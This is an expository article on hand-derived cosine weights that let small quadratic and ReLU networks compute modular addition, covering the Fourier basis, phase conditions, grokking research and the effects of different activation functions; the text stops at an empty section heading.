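# Closed-form weights for modular arithmetic in small neural networks

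## The task, the network and the Fourier basis

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus p. The result, written (a + b) mod p, is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Clocks use p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. The possible results, the integers from 0 to p − 1, are called residues.

Researchers train small networks on modular addition to study the networks themselves, because they can inspect every weight afterwards. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) compare the resulting models to the fruit flies of neuroscience, easy to produce by the thousand and small enough to map in full. The trained weights are often cosine waves. One can also write such weights down by formula, without any training, and prove with school trigonometry that they give the right answers.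 Researchers can then compare the derived weights with those found by gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the error.

### The task and the network

The modulus p is usually an odd prime such as 67, 97 or 113. The complete addition table has one entry for each of the p² ordered pairs (a, b), or 12,769 entries for p = 113. In a typical experiment, the network trains on a random part of the table and is tested on the rest.

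Each input is a one-hot vector. Residue a becomes e_a, a list of p numbers with a 1 in position a and 0 everywhere else. This encoding discards how close the residues are as numbers, so e_3 is as far from e_4 as from e_60. If the final weights reflect the circular order of the residues, that order came from the pattern of answers in the training pairs. The output is also a list of p numbers, called logits, which score the candidate answers. The prediction is the answer with the highest logit, and the target is the one-hot vector of (a + b) mod p.

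Most of the exact mathematics concerns a two-layer network with quadratic activation:

f(a, b) = W (U e_a + V e_b)²

U and V have N rows and p columns, W has p rows and N columns, and the square acts on each of the N hidden neurons separately. N is the width. Multiplying U by e_a simply picks out column a, so the logit for candidate c is

f_c(a, b) = Σ_j W[c, j] (U[j, a] + V[j, b])²

with j running over the hidden neurons. Each neuron therefore owns three lists of p numbers, one indexed by the first input, one by the second and one by the answer. That makes 3Np weights in total, the count that Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives for a network of this kind without bias terms. The number is often large compared with the table. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, train networks with p = 113 and N = 2,000, which comes to 678,000 weights for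 12,769 possible inputs.

Some papers change this formula slightly, replacing the square with another activation function or adding constant scaling factors. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same matrix for both inputs, U = V, so swapping a and b does not change the output.

The network needs some nonlinearity. Without the square, the logit for c would be a function of a plus a function of b, g_c(a) + h_c(b). For any fixed a, the right answer takes each residue exactly once as b runs through all the residues, and likewise for fixed b. Averaged over all pairs (a, b), the logit of the right answer therefore equals the average logit of all answers, so the right answer cannot have the highest logit for every pair. The square removes this limit because (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v², and the cross term 2uv depends on both inputs jointly.

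### Cosine waves on p residues

A cosine wave of frequency k gives residue x the value cos(2πkx/p + φ), where the phase φ shifts the wave sideways. The wave repeats k times over the p residues, so replacing x by x + p adds k full turns and leaves the value unchanged. The value therefore depends only on x mod p. Frequencies k and p − k give the same set of waves, so when p is odd there are (p − 1)/2 distinct nonzero frequencies, which is three for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113.

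Any list of p numbers g(0), …, g(p − 1) is a constant plus one such wave per frequency. The discrete Fourier transform finds them. For each k it computes the complex number

ĝ(k) = Σ_x g(x) e^(−2πikx/p)

and the wave of frequency k has amplitude 2|ĝ(k)|/p and a phase equal to the angle of ĝ(k). One constant and (p − 1)/2 pairs of amplitude and phase make p numbers again, so the transform loses nothing; it only describes the list in other coordinates. A "single-frequency neuron" is one whose weight lists, after this transform, each have one large amplitude, at the same k, and almost nothing elsewhere.

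These coordinates suit the task because adding b to a residue shifts it by b places, and shifting a cosine wave changes only its phase, here by 2πkb/p. Wang and colleagues express this using the matrices that shift a list by 0, 1, …, p − 1 places. These matrices all commute, and their common eigenvectors are the Fourier waves in complex form.

Two identities do the rest of the work. The product-to-sum identity is

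cos α cos β = ½ cos(α + β) + ½ cos(α − β).

If a neuron's input weights are u = cos(2πka/p) and v = cos(2πkb/p), the cross term 2uv in the square (u + v)² equals cos(2πk(a + b)/p) + cos(2πk(a − b)/p). The wave in a + b is the useful part. Hand-written weights have to cancel the wave in a − b and the waves in 2a and 2b that come from u² and v², or keep them small. The output weights can then combine waves in a + b into cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is largest when c is the right answer.

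One frequency alone gives a shallow peak. For p = 113 the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), only 0.0015 below the maximum of 1. Adding all the frequencies makes the peak sharp. Write s for a + b − c, the distance of a candidate from the right answer. Then

Σ cos(2πks/p), over k = 1 to (p − 1)/2, equals (p − 1)/2 if s = 0 mod p, and −1/2 otherwise.

The case s = 0 is immediate, since every cosine is 1. For any other s, let ω = e^(2πis/p). The geometric series 1 + ω + … + ω^(p−1) equals (ω^p − 1)/(ω − 1), which is 0 because ω^p = 1 and ω is not 1. The real part of the series is 1 plus twice the cosine sum, as k and p − k contribute equally, so the cosine sum is −1/2. For p = 7 one can check this by hand:

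| s | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.6235 | −0.2225 | −0.9010 | −0.5 |
| 2 or 5 | −0.2225 | −0.9010 | 0.6235 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | −0.9010 | 0.6235 | −0.2225 | −0.5 |

The sums for the wrong answers all contain the same three cosine values in different orders, so they are equal. The sum for the right answer is larger by p/2, here 3.5. Multiplying each sum by 2/p and adding 1/p gives exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, which is the target vector. The target therefore contains every nonzero frequency with equal weight.

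### Three meanings of "solves"

Papers on this task use words such as "solution" and "exact" for claims of different strength.

The weakest useful claim is that the right answer gets the highest logit on all p² inputs. This means that the margin, the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of a wrong one, is always positive. A single frequency can achieve this. Pearce and colleagues give weights for five or more quadratic neurons, all of frequency 1, that produce logits proportional to cos²(π(a − b)/p) cos(2π(a + b − c)/p), and they call the solution provably exact. For odd p the first factor is never zero, so the right answer always has the highest logit. The margin can be very small, however. With p = 67 and inputs 33 apart, it is about 2.4 millionths of the largest logit over all inputs.

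Perfect accuracy also leaves the training loss largely undetermined. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, so a network that spreads its probability evenly over the p possible answers has a loss of log p. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that a network that classifies every training pair correctly can have any cross-entropy between 0 and log p. One of their theorems concerns such networks when the loss stays within 0.0201 of log p.

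Zero squared error is a stricter requirement, since the output must equal the target vector. Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, relaxes it slightly by subtracting the mean over the p outputs before measuring the error, so adding a constant to all the logits has no effect. The target contains every frequency, so the network must too. Tian constructs such solutions with four or six hidden neurons per frequency. At p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, so using six neurons for each takes 336 neurons.

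Other results hold only in the limit of large width. Gromov's formula gives the neurons random phases so that the unwanted waves average out. Its error tends to zero as the width N grows, but is not zero at any finite N. Tian describes this solution as assuming infinite width, which is fair if the goal is zero error, but the formula already attains perfect accuracy at finite widths. Wang and colleagues prove a related limit for neurons with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative inputs with zero. With random phases, the probability of a right answer tends to 1 as the width grows. Their bound is very loose. For p = 113, it guarantees nothing below roughly nine billion neurons, partly because the proof allows for the worst case, in which every neuron has the same frequency.

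### Grokking and the discovery of the cosine algorithm

A network with far more weights than training pairs can memorize the training answers without learning a rule that works for other pairs. Such a network sometimes shows grokking. It reaches full accuracy on the training pairs early but stays near chance on the test pairs for a long time. Then, as training continues on the same pairs, test accuracy rises steeply, often to 100%.

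Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the architecture behind large language models, in which an operation called attention passes information between positions in a sequence. The network had to fill in missing entries in tables of operations on abstract symbols. In their best-known run, on division mod 97 with half the table for training, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half took nearly a million steps to reach that level. Delays this long appeared when the training set was close to the smallest that worked; with more data, training and held-out accuracy rose together. With weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the other changes to training they tried. In a plot of the output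 weights for modular addition, the residues lay around a circle.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained the circle in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113 and analyzed the trained network. The Fourier transform of its input weights was large at only six frequencies, and later layers made significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The network turned a and b into sines and cosines at those frequencies, combined them by trigonometric identities into waves in a + b, and scored each candidate c by a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the frequencies k. That sum accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Interventions supported this interpretation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the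 five lowered it by 70%. Five frequencies out of 56 are enough to give the right answer the highest logit, though they cannot reproduce the one-hot target.

In the same analysis, Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network performed with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. The cosine mechanism had been growing for thousands of passes through the data before test accuracy moved, and the jump in accuracy came as weight decay removed the memorized answers. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of such internal measures of progress. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) goes further and suggests that grokking only sharpens an algorithm already present in the weights.

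Whether grokking needs weight decay depends on the set-up. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without some form of regularization, whereas Gromov's two-layer networks grokked under plain gradient descent with squared error. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and even outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression. A delayed jump in accuracy therefore does not prove that a network has cosine weights, and one has to inspect the weights to find out.

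### Kinds of evidence

Taking a trained network apart shows which mechanism it uses, which Wang and colleagues call the reverse question. The forward question, why training should produce that mechanism from the data, needs other evidence. Constructions prove that cosine weights are sufficient, but leave open whether gradient descent finds them. Measurements compare the weights of trained networks with the formulas at each frequency and phase. Optimality theorems identify the best solutions under a stated criterion, such as the largest margin for a given size of weights. Bounds on data establish how many training pairs a method needs before it can fill in the rest of the table. Analyses of training follow the weights from their random start, usually under simplifying assumptions such as very small initial weights or infinitely small steps.

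## Weights that add two numbers, derived by hand

In Gromov's formula every hidden neuron has one frequency k and three phases, φ_u, φ_v and φ_w. These four numbers fix all the weights of neuron j:

U[j, a] = cos(2πka/p + φ_u)

V[j, b] = cos(2πkb/p + φ_v)

W[c, j] = cos(2πkc/p + φ_w)

What remains is to choose the phases so that the network adds.

### Expanding one neuron

Write A, B and C for the three angles inside the cosines. The neuron then contributes (cos A + cos B)² cos C to the logit of candidate c. Since cos² A = ½ + ½ cos 2A, and by the product-to-sum identity, the square is

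(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

Multiplying by cos C splits each of the four waves on the right into two, and the constant 1 becomes cos C. That makes nine waves, of which only one compares a + b with c:

½ cos(A + B − C) = ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ_u + φ_v − φ_w).

For arbitrary phases this wave peaks at the wrong candidate, and at a different one in each neuron. The phase condition

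φ_u + φ_v = φ_w

removes the shift. The wave then peaks at c = a + b in every neuron, whatever values φ_u and φ_v have. The other eight waves still carry a phase:

| Wave in | Height | Remaining phase |
|---|---|---|
| a + b − c | 1/2 | 0 |
| c | 1 | φ_u + φ_v |
| a + b + c | 1/2 | 2φ_u + 2φ_v |
| a − b + c | 1/2 | 2φ_u |
| a − b − c | 1/2 | −2φ_v |
| 2a − c | 1/4 | φ_u − φ_v |
| 2b − c | 1/4 | φ_v − φ_u |
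| 2a + c | 1/4 | 3φ_u + φ_v |
| 2b + c | 1/4 | φ_u + 3φ_v |

(Gromov's printed expansion has misprints in the 2b waves and in the wave in c alone; the table gives the corrected phases.)

A single neuron cannot add, even when its phases satisfy the condition. The square is non-negative and does not depend on c, so it only scales the fixed list cos C, and the neuron favors the same answer for every input. The useful wave appears only in a sum over neurons with different phases, where the other eight waves can cancel.

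Waves of one frequency with phases ψ₁, ψ₂, … cancel for every input exactly when the numbers e^(iψ₁), e^(iψ₂), … sum to zero. The waves in 2a − c and 2b − c have opposite phases, so one requirement covers both. Within each frequency, the average of e^(iψ) over the neurons must therefore be zero for each of seven combinations ψ: φ_u + φ_v, 2φ_u + 2φ_v, 2φ_u, 2φ_v, φ_u − φ_v, 3φ_u + φ_v and φ_u + 3φ_v. A group of n neurons that meets all seven requirements outputs only (n/2) cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). Summing these outputs over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies produces the sharp peak at the right answer.

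Most of the seven requirements come from using real weights. A real cosine is the sum of two complex waves that rotate in opposite directions, and each wave adds its own cross terms. Gromov also gives a version whose weights are complex exponentials. In that version, the square has only three terms, in 2a, 2b and a + b, and only the combination φ_u − φ_v still has to average out.

### Random phases and designed phases

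Gromov picks φ_u and φ_v at random, uniformly around the circle, and sets φ_w to their sum. With many neurons per frequency, all seven averages are then close to zero, but not exactly zero. At the right answer, the useful waves of N neurons are in phase and add up to N/2. The eight unwanted waves of a single neuron have a combined variance of about 1, so their sum over N independent neurons has a typical size of √N. The error is therefore about 2/√N of the useful peak, or 10% for 400 neurons and 2% for 10,000. The formula becomes more accurate as the network gets wider, with the extra neurons repeating the same frequencies at different phases.

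Chosen phases do better than random ones. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, needed an exact network as a step in a proof about margins, and built one with eight neurons per frequency. Their starting point is the wave they want. Writing x, y and z for 2πka/p, 2πkb/p and 2πkc/p,

cos(x + y − z) = cos x cos y cos z − sin x sin y cos z + sin x cos y sin z + cos x sin y sin z.

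Each of the four products comes from two neurons, by a difference of squares:

(u + v)² w − (u − v)² w = 4uvw.

The second neuron is a copy of the first with the signs of v and w reversed. The terms u²w and v²w cancel within the pair, so no averaging over a crowd of neurons is necessary. A sine is a cosine shifted by a quarter turn and a change of sign is a shift by half a turn, so all eight neurons still have Gromov's form and satisfy the phase condition:

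| Product | Phases (φ_u, φ_v, φ_w) of one neuron | Phases of its partner |
|---|---|---|
| cos x cos y cos z | (0, 0, 0) | (0, π, π) |
| −sin x sin y cos z | (π/2, −π/2, 0) | (π/2, π/2, π) |
| sin x cos y sin z | (−π/2, 0, −π/2) | (−π/2, π, π/2) |
| cos x sin y sin z | (0, −π/2, −π/2) | (0, π/2, π/2) |

Readers can use the table to check the seven averages. For example, the combination 2φ_u equals 0 in four neurons and π or −π in the other four, so its arrows sum to zero. Together the eight neurons output 4 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where the coefficient 4 matches n/2 for n = 8.

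With eight neurons for each of (p − 1)/2 frequencies, the width is 4(p − 1), or 384 for p = 97. The right answer then has a logit of 2(p − 1) = 192 and every wrong answer has −2. (In their proof, Morwani and colleagues print the sum of the cosines for a wrong answer as 0, where it is −1/2. The proof only needs the wrong answers to tie, and they do.)

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) independently derived a similar network in *Why Do You Grok?*. They combine the same sines and cosines in groups of eight, but k takes all p values from 0 to p − 1, so the width is 8p. Because frequency zero is included, the wrong answers score exactly 0 and the right one scores 4p, which makes the output a multiple of the one-hot target. The last line of their printed proof has a minus sign before a product of sines where the identity requires a plus. With the minus sign, the logits would peak at −(a + b).

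Frequencies k and p − k are equivalent, so 4p neurons are enough when p is odd, as Mohamadi and colleagues note. Frequency zero needs only one neuron with constant weights, which raises every logit by the same amount. A network can therefore produce the one-hot target with 4(p − 1) + 1 neurons, or 385 for p = 97. Fewer neurons are possible, since Tian's constructions use as few as four for some frequencies.

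One can also widen an exact network without changing what it computes. Each neuron's output is a product of three weights, so multiplying all its weights by λ multiplies its output by λ³. Replacing every neuron with m copies and dividing their weights by the cube root of m therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Mohamadi and colleagues use this to show that exact solutions exist at every width above 8p, and that the largest weight required shrinks as the network gets wider.

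### One input table for both numbers

Many networks apply the same input weights to both numbers, U = V, as He and colleagues do. Then φ_u = φ_v = φ in every neuron, and the phase condition becomes φ_w = 2φ. The waves in 2a − c and 2b − c have phase φ_u − φ_v = 0, so they add up in step, as the useful wave does, and no choice of φ can cancel them. The other six waves have phases 2φ or 4φ, up to sign, and disappear if the averages of e^(2iφ) and e^(4iφ) are zero within each frequency.

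He and colleagues prove what is left over. Suppose that every frequency has n such neurons with weights of height 1, and write [c = d] for 1 if c and d are equal mod p and 0 otherwise. The logit of candidate c is

(n/2) (−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b]).

With p = 97, a = 10, b = 30 and n = 8 neurons per frequency, the right answer, 40, has a logit of 190. Candidates 20 and 60, which are 2a and 2b, each have 93, and all others have −4. The right answer leads the runners-up by 97, or np/8 in general. With separate input tables, the same number of neurons gives a lead of 194.

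The right answer still wins because the useful wave is twice as high as either of the spurious ones, and for odd p the spurious peaks never land on the same wrong candidate. They coincide only when a = b, and then both sit on the right answer, 2a, and raise it further. One can also see this frequency by frequency. The three surviving waves of a neuron combine into

cos²(πk(a − b)/p) cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

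the expression that Pearce and colleagues found for a single frequency. The first factor is never negative, so no frequency ever prefers a wrong answer. It does vary with k, however, and so gives the frequencies unequal weight for any particular pair of inputs. This unevenness keeps the cosines from canceling at 2a and 2b.

The spurious peaks matter little for classification. If the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by at least L, the total probability of a wrong answer is below p·e^(−L), and scaling up the weights makes L arbitrarily large. For p = 97, a lead of 9.2 keeps that probability under 1%. Under squared error, the peaks add error that scaling the weights cannot remove. Gromov's pure cosines cannot cancel the peaks, but additional neurons can, even with a shared table, if their input weights are a constant plus a wave of frequency 2k and their output weights have frequency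 k.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows how much the phases matter. They wrote down networks of 128 neurons for p = 23, with all 11 frequencies, but spread the phases φ over only part of the circle. The right-hand column below is the size of the average of e^(2iφ) over each arc, which should be zero:

| Arc covered by φ | Cross-entropy loss | Average of e^(2iφ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4π | 4.82 | 0.76 |
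| 0.8π | 0.002 | 0.23 |
| 1.2π | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.16 |
| 1.6π | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| 2π | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 |

With the shortest arc, the loss is higher than the 3.14 of a network that gives all 23 answers equal probability. The loss follows the right-hand column, as expected from the derivation. It does not fall steadily as the arc widens, and is higher at 1.6π than at 1.2π. An arc of exactly π should work as well as the full circle, because 2φ and 4φ then cover whole turns.

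### One frequency against many

A single frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin. With p = 97 and separate input tables, as before, one group of eight neurons can be scaled to output cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The right answer then scores 1 − cos(2π/97), or about 0.0021, higher than the best wrong one.

A network of 48 units has 384 neurons. If all 48 units have the same frequency, the gap is 48 times as large as for a single unit, about 0.10. If each has a different frequency, the right answer scores 48 and every wrong answer scores −1/2. The gap is then 48.5, about 480 times as large, with the same number of neurons and weights of the same size.

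The improvement occurs because each frequency gives its highest wrong-answer scores to a different pair of candidates, and the other frequencies give that pair lower scores. For frequency 1, the pair is the two candidates next to the right answer. For frequency 2, it is the two candidates 48 steps away, because twice 48 is 96, which is −1 mod 97.

No other mixture of frequencies can raise the smallest lead above 48.5. At any frequency, the cosines over all 97 candidates add up to zero. The right answer's cosine is 1, so the 96 wrong answers average −1/96, and the right answer leads that average by 97/96. With 48 units, its average lead is therefore 48.5, whichever frequencies the units use. The smallest lead cannot exceed this average, and using all 48 frequencies reaches it because the lead is then the same over every wrong answer. With one frequency, the lead ranges from 0.10 over the nearest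 candidates to almost 96 over those on the far side of the circle. Morwani and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove a theorem about all networks of this form.

Intermediate numbers of frequencies give intermediate results. He and colleagues kept 128 neurons and p = 23, spread the phases over the full circle and varied only how many frequencies the neurons shared. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. These networks have a shared input table, so their margins differ from those in the example above, but using more frequencies helps just as clearly.

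### From addition to other functions

The derivation depends on a and b only through the angles 2πka/p and 2πkb/p. Gromov therefore replaces these angles with 2πk·f₁(a)/p and 2πk·f₂(b)/p, where f₁ and f₂ are any functions from residues to residues, and keeps the output weights unchanged. The same proof shows that the network then computes f₁(a) + f₂(b) mod p. It subtracts when f₁(a) = a and f₂(b) = −b. With f₁(a) = a² and f₂(b) = b² it computes a² + b² mod p, and Gromov reports 100% accuracy for these weights.

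The change relabels the columns of the input tables, so that column a of the new table is column f₁(a) of the old one. The functions need not be invertible. For example, a² gives a and −a identical columns. The relabeled weights are generally not a single wave in a, so a researcher looking for one large Fourier amplitude could miss the structure. In the a² example, the weights still form a cosine when plotted against a² mod p.

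A function applied to the sum can go into the output weights. To compute F(f₁(a) + f₂(b)), Gromov uses

W[c, j] = cos(2πk·F⁻¹(c)/p + φ_w),

which gives candidate c the score that F⁻¹(c) would have had in plain addition. This works whenever F is invertible. The fifth power mod 97 is an example, because 5 and 96 have no common factor.

Squaring is not invertible, since x and −x have the same square. For (a + b)², the formula can use only one of the two square roots of each nonzero square c. The network is right when a + b is the root used, but no output has a peak when a + b is the other root. The roots used are zero and half of the other residues, so the network is right for (p + 1)/2 of the p possible sums. For p = 97 that is 50.5%, and Gromov measures about 51%. More generally, he expects an accuracy of about 100%/m when F maps m residues to each value.

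This ceiling belongs to the formula and not to the network. The output layer is linear, so one can add the output weights for both roots:

W[c, j] = cos(2πkr/p + φ_w) + cos(−2πkr/p + φ_w), where r² = c mod p.

The candidate c = 0 has only one root, so it needs only one cosine. Candidates that are not squares get zero weights. Each nonzero square then has peaks at a + b = r and a + b = −r, and with exact phases the accuracy is 100%. Adding cosines in this way works for any F. When Gromov trained a network on (a + b)², its outputs responded along both branches of the square root, whereas those of the one-root formula respond along only one.

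### What a construction proves

The identities above prove that a quadratic network with 4(p − 1) neurons can add mod p without error. They do not show that training finds these weights, because other exact solutions exist. Morwani and colleagues give one that does not use waves. It has two neurons for every pair (a₀, b₀). In the first, U has a 1 at a₀ and V has a 1 at b₀; in the second, V has a −1 at b₀ instead. Their output weights are 1/4 and −1/4 at the right answer and zero elsewhere. By the same difference of squares, the two neurons together output 1 at the right answer if the input is (a₀, b₀), and 0 otherwise. The network is a lookup table with 2p² neurons, or 18,818 for p = 97. It could store a table of random answers equally well, and it has no answer for a pair whose two neurons are left out.

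Both networks fit the full addition table perfectly, so zero error on that table does not distinguish them. Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent produces the cosine version. Gromov concludes that gradient descent finds approximately his solution. Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained networks of the same form, write in a footnote that this did not seem to be the case in their experience.

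## How the activation function changes the solution

The derivation relies on the product 2uv in the expanded square. Most networks use other activations, most commonly ReLU. Gromov's cosine weights also work with ReLU if the network is wide enough, even though ReLU contains no explicit product. Sine and higher powers require different weights.

### ReLU as half an absolute value

ReLU is the sum of an odd function and an even one:

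max(x, 0) = x/2 + |x|/2.

The linear half cannot help, since a network without a nonlinearity cannot add mod p. Suppose every neuron with input phases φ_u and φ_v has a partner with phases φ_u + π and φ_v + π. The partner receives the same input with the opposite sign. By the phase condition, its output phase is φ_u + φ_v + 2π, which differs from the first neuron's by a full turn, so the two have identical output weights. Their linear halves cancel, and together they act as one neuron with activation |x|. Random phases form such pairs only approximately, so the linear halves cancel on average.

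With A and B again standing for the angles inside the two input cosines,

|cos A + cos B| = 2 |cos((A + B)/2)| |cos((A − B)/2)|,

and the absolute value of a cosine is an infinite sum of waves:

|cos s| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos 2s − (4/15π) cos 4s + (4/35π) cos 6s − …

For s = (A + B)/2, the second term in the Fourier series of |cos s| is the wave in A + B that the network needs. The quadratic network has cos² s instead of |cos s|, and cos² s equals ½ + ½ cos 2s, which has no higher harmonics. The absolute value adds harmonics in 2(A + B), 3(A + B) and so on, each with its own phase, and no finite set of phases cancels all of them. The cosine construction is therefore only approximate for ReLU.

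The error falls quickly as the width grows. In a network with a shared input table and a square activation, eight equally spaced phases per frequency remove every unwanted wave that a choice of phase can remove. With ReLU, the largest such wave still has 8.6% of the useful wave's height for eight phases, and 1.5% for sixteen. Summing over phases approximates an average over the whole circle, much as a numerical integral does.

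One advantage of ReLU over the square is that, with a shared table, its spurious peaks are lower relative to the peak at the right answer. The height of the useful wave of frequency k is proportional to |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| with ReLU and to the square of that cosine in the quadratic network. As a result, the spurious peaks at 2a and 2b are about a third as high as the correct peak with ReLU, compared with half as high in the quadratic network.

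### Swapping the activation after training

He and colleagues tested the role of the even part directly. They trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons on the complete addition table for p = 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without changing any weights:

| Activation after the swap | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (no swap) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% |
| \|x\| | 0.000 | 100% |
| x² | 0.000 | 100% |
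| x⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| x⁸ | 0.051 | 100% |
| log(1 + e^(2x)) | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 100% |
| e^x | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
| x | 4.25 | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.89 | 3.6% |

The two odd functions reduce accuracy to about chance, which is 4.3% for 23 answers. Their losses are higher than 3.14, the loss of a uniform guess. The functions that keep full accuracy all have an even part, including e^x, whose even part is the hyperbolic cosine.

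Shifting both A and B by π reverses the sign of cos A + cos B but leaves cos(A + B) unchanged. An odd activation changes sign under this shift, so its output, averaged over the phases, contains no wave in A + B. The trained network comes close to this average. He et al. measured the means of e^(iφ), e^(2iφ), e^(3iφ) and e^(4iφ) over the neurons of one frequency and found all four near zero. The solution for the square activation already required the second and fourth means to vanish. The linear part cancels when the first and third vanish too.

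Whether an odd activation such as tanh generalizes may depend on whether the neurons have biases. Wang and colleagues trained networks without biases and found that tanh generalized very poorly, while the square and ReLU succeeded with suitable weight decay. They attribute this to training from small weights, where the activation's second derivative at zero drives the growth of the waves. For tanh, that derivative is zero. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, however, tanh networks with biases reached 99.6% accuracy on held-out pairs. In some of their neurons the phases met the usual condition, φ_w = φ_u + φ_v, and in others φ_w was φ_u + φ_v + π.

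Biases probably explain both facts. When β is nonzero, tanh(x + β) is not odd in x, and its curvature at x = 0 has the opposite sign to β. A neuron with negative curvature produces the useful wave upside down, and shifting the phase of its output weights by π corrects this. The paper doesn't explain the tanh case, but another of its results is consistent with this explanation. When the tanh networks were rebuilt from ideal waves with all biases set to zero, accuracy fell to 0.8%, about chance for p = 97.

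### Why accuracy tends to 1

To prove that wide ReLU networks with cosine weights become reliable, Wang and colleagues fix one input pair and let the phases be random and independent. The series for |cos s| then gives the average contribution of a neuron of frequency k to candidate c:

(4/3π²) cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

For the right answer this is 4/(3π²), or about 0.135, and for any wrong answer it is smaller. Call the smallest difference Δ. Every single contribution lies between −2 and 2, so Hoeffding's inequality applies: the average of N independent bounded quantities strays from its mean by a given amount with a probability that falls exponentially in N. If all p averaged logits stay within Δ/3 of their means, the right answer wins. The probability that this fails is at most

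2p · exp(−NΔ²/72).

The result depends heavily on Δ, the gap between the mean logits. If every neuron has the same frequency, Δ is only 0.0002 for p = 113, so the bound needs billions of neurons in the worst case. If the neurons are split equally among all 56 frequencies, Δ rises to 0.136, and the bound becomes informative at about 21,000 neurons for one input pair. Covering all p² pairs at once multiplies the failure probability by p² and raises the requirement to about 58,000 neurons.

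Real networks need far fewer neurons than Hoeffding's inequality suggests, because the inequality uses only the range of each contribution and ignores its much smaller variance. With p = 97 and all frequencies in use, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* measured an average accuracy of 97.9% for 256 ReLU neurons with random phases, and 99.99% for 512.

### Square waves

The same paper also covers square-wave weights. A square wave is the sign of a cosine, so it takes only the values 1 and −1. If both lists of input weights are square waves, a neuron receives 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU lets only the 2 through. The neuron is therefore active exactly when a and b each lie on a particular half of the circle. Averaged over random phases, these neurons still produce a cosine in a + b − c if the output weights are cosines. The mean output for the right answer is 2/π², or 0.203, which is 50%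 larger than with cosine input weights.

The variance rises as well, so the paper compares the constructions by their signal-to-noise ratio, the mean contribution of a neuron to the right answer's logit divided by its standard deviation. Accuracies are averages over 40 random choices of phases, for p = 97:

| Input weights | Output weights | Mean | Variance | Signal-to-noise | 128 neurons | 256 neurons | 512 neurons |
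|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.281 | 74.8% | 97.9% | 99.99% |
| Square | Cosine | 0.203 | 0.459 | 0.299 | 79.7% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Square | Square | 0.250 | 0.938 | 0.258 | 65.1% | 93.8% | 99.9% |

The ratio leaves out the wrong answers' logits, but it ranks the three constructions correctly. For a quadratic neuron with cosine weights, the same calculation gives a mean of 1/2, a variance of 1.0625 and a ratio of 0.485; for |x| the ratio is 0.41. Noise relative to the signal falls with the square root of the width, so a ReLU network should need about three times as many neurons as a quadratic one. This roughly matches the measured accuracies of 95.6% with 64 quadratic neurons and 92.2% with 192 ReLU neurons. With the square as activation, cosine inputs gave higher accuracy than square-wave inputs at every width where accuracy was below 100%.

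Training can also produce square waves. In ReLU networks with 256 neurons, trained with strong weight decay on 30% of the pairs for p = 97, most neurons ended with input weights close to two values, with intermediate values only where the wave changes sign. Among the four other activations tested, the phase condition held for GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, and for the square, but none of the four produced square waves.

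These waves have a shape between a cosine and a square wave. A square wave's third harmonic is one third as high as its main wave, and its fifth is one fifth as high. In the widest networks, the trained weights reached ratios of about 0.22 and 0.07. He et al. trained ReLU networks on the full table for p = 23 and found weights that cosines fit almost perfectly, so ReLU alone does not determine the shape. The two experiments differ in modulus, training data, weight decay and the sharing of the input table, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

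The paper suggests that training favors square waves because they are more accurate with ReLU. Its own data make this doubtful, because the trained weights get closer to square waves as the network widens, even though the accuracy advantage of square waves nearly disappears by 512 neurons.

### Sine and the two-neuron network

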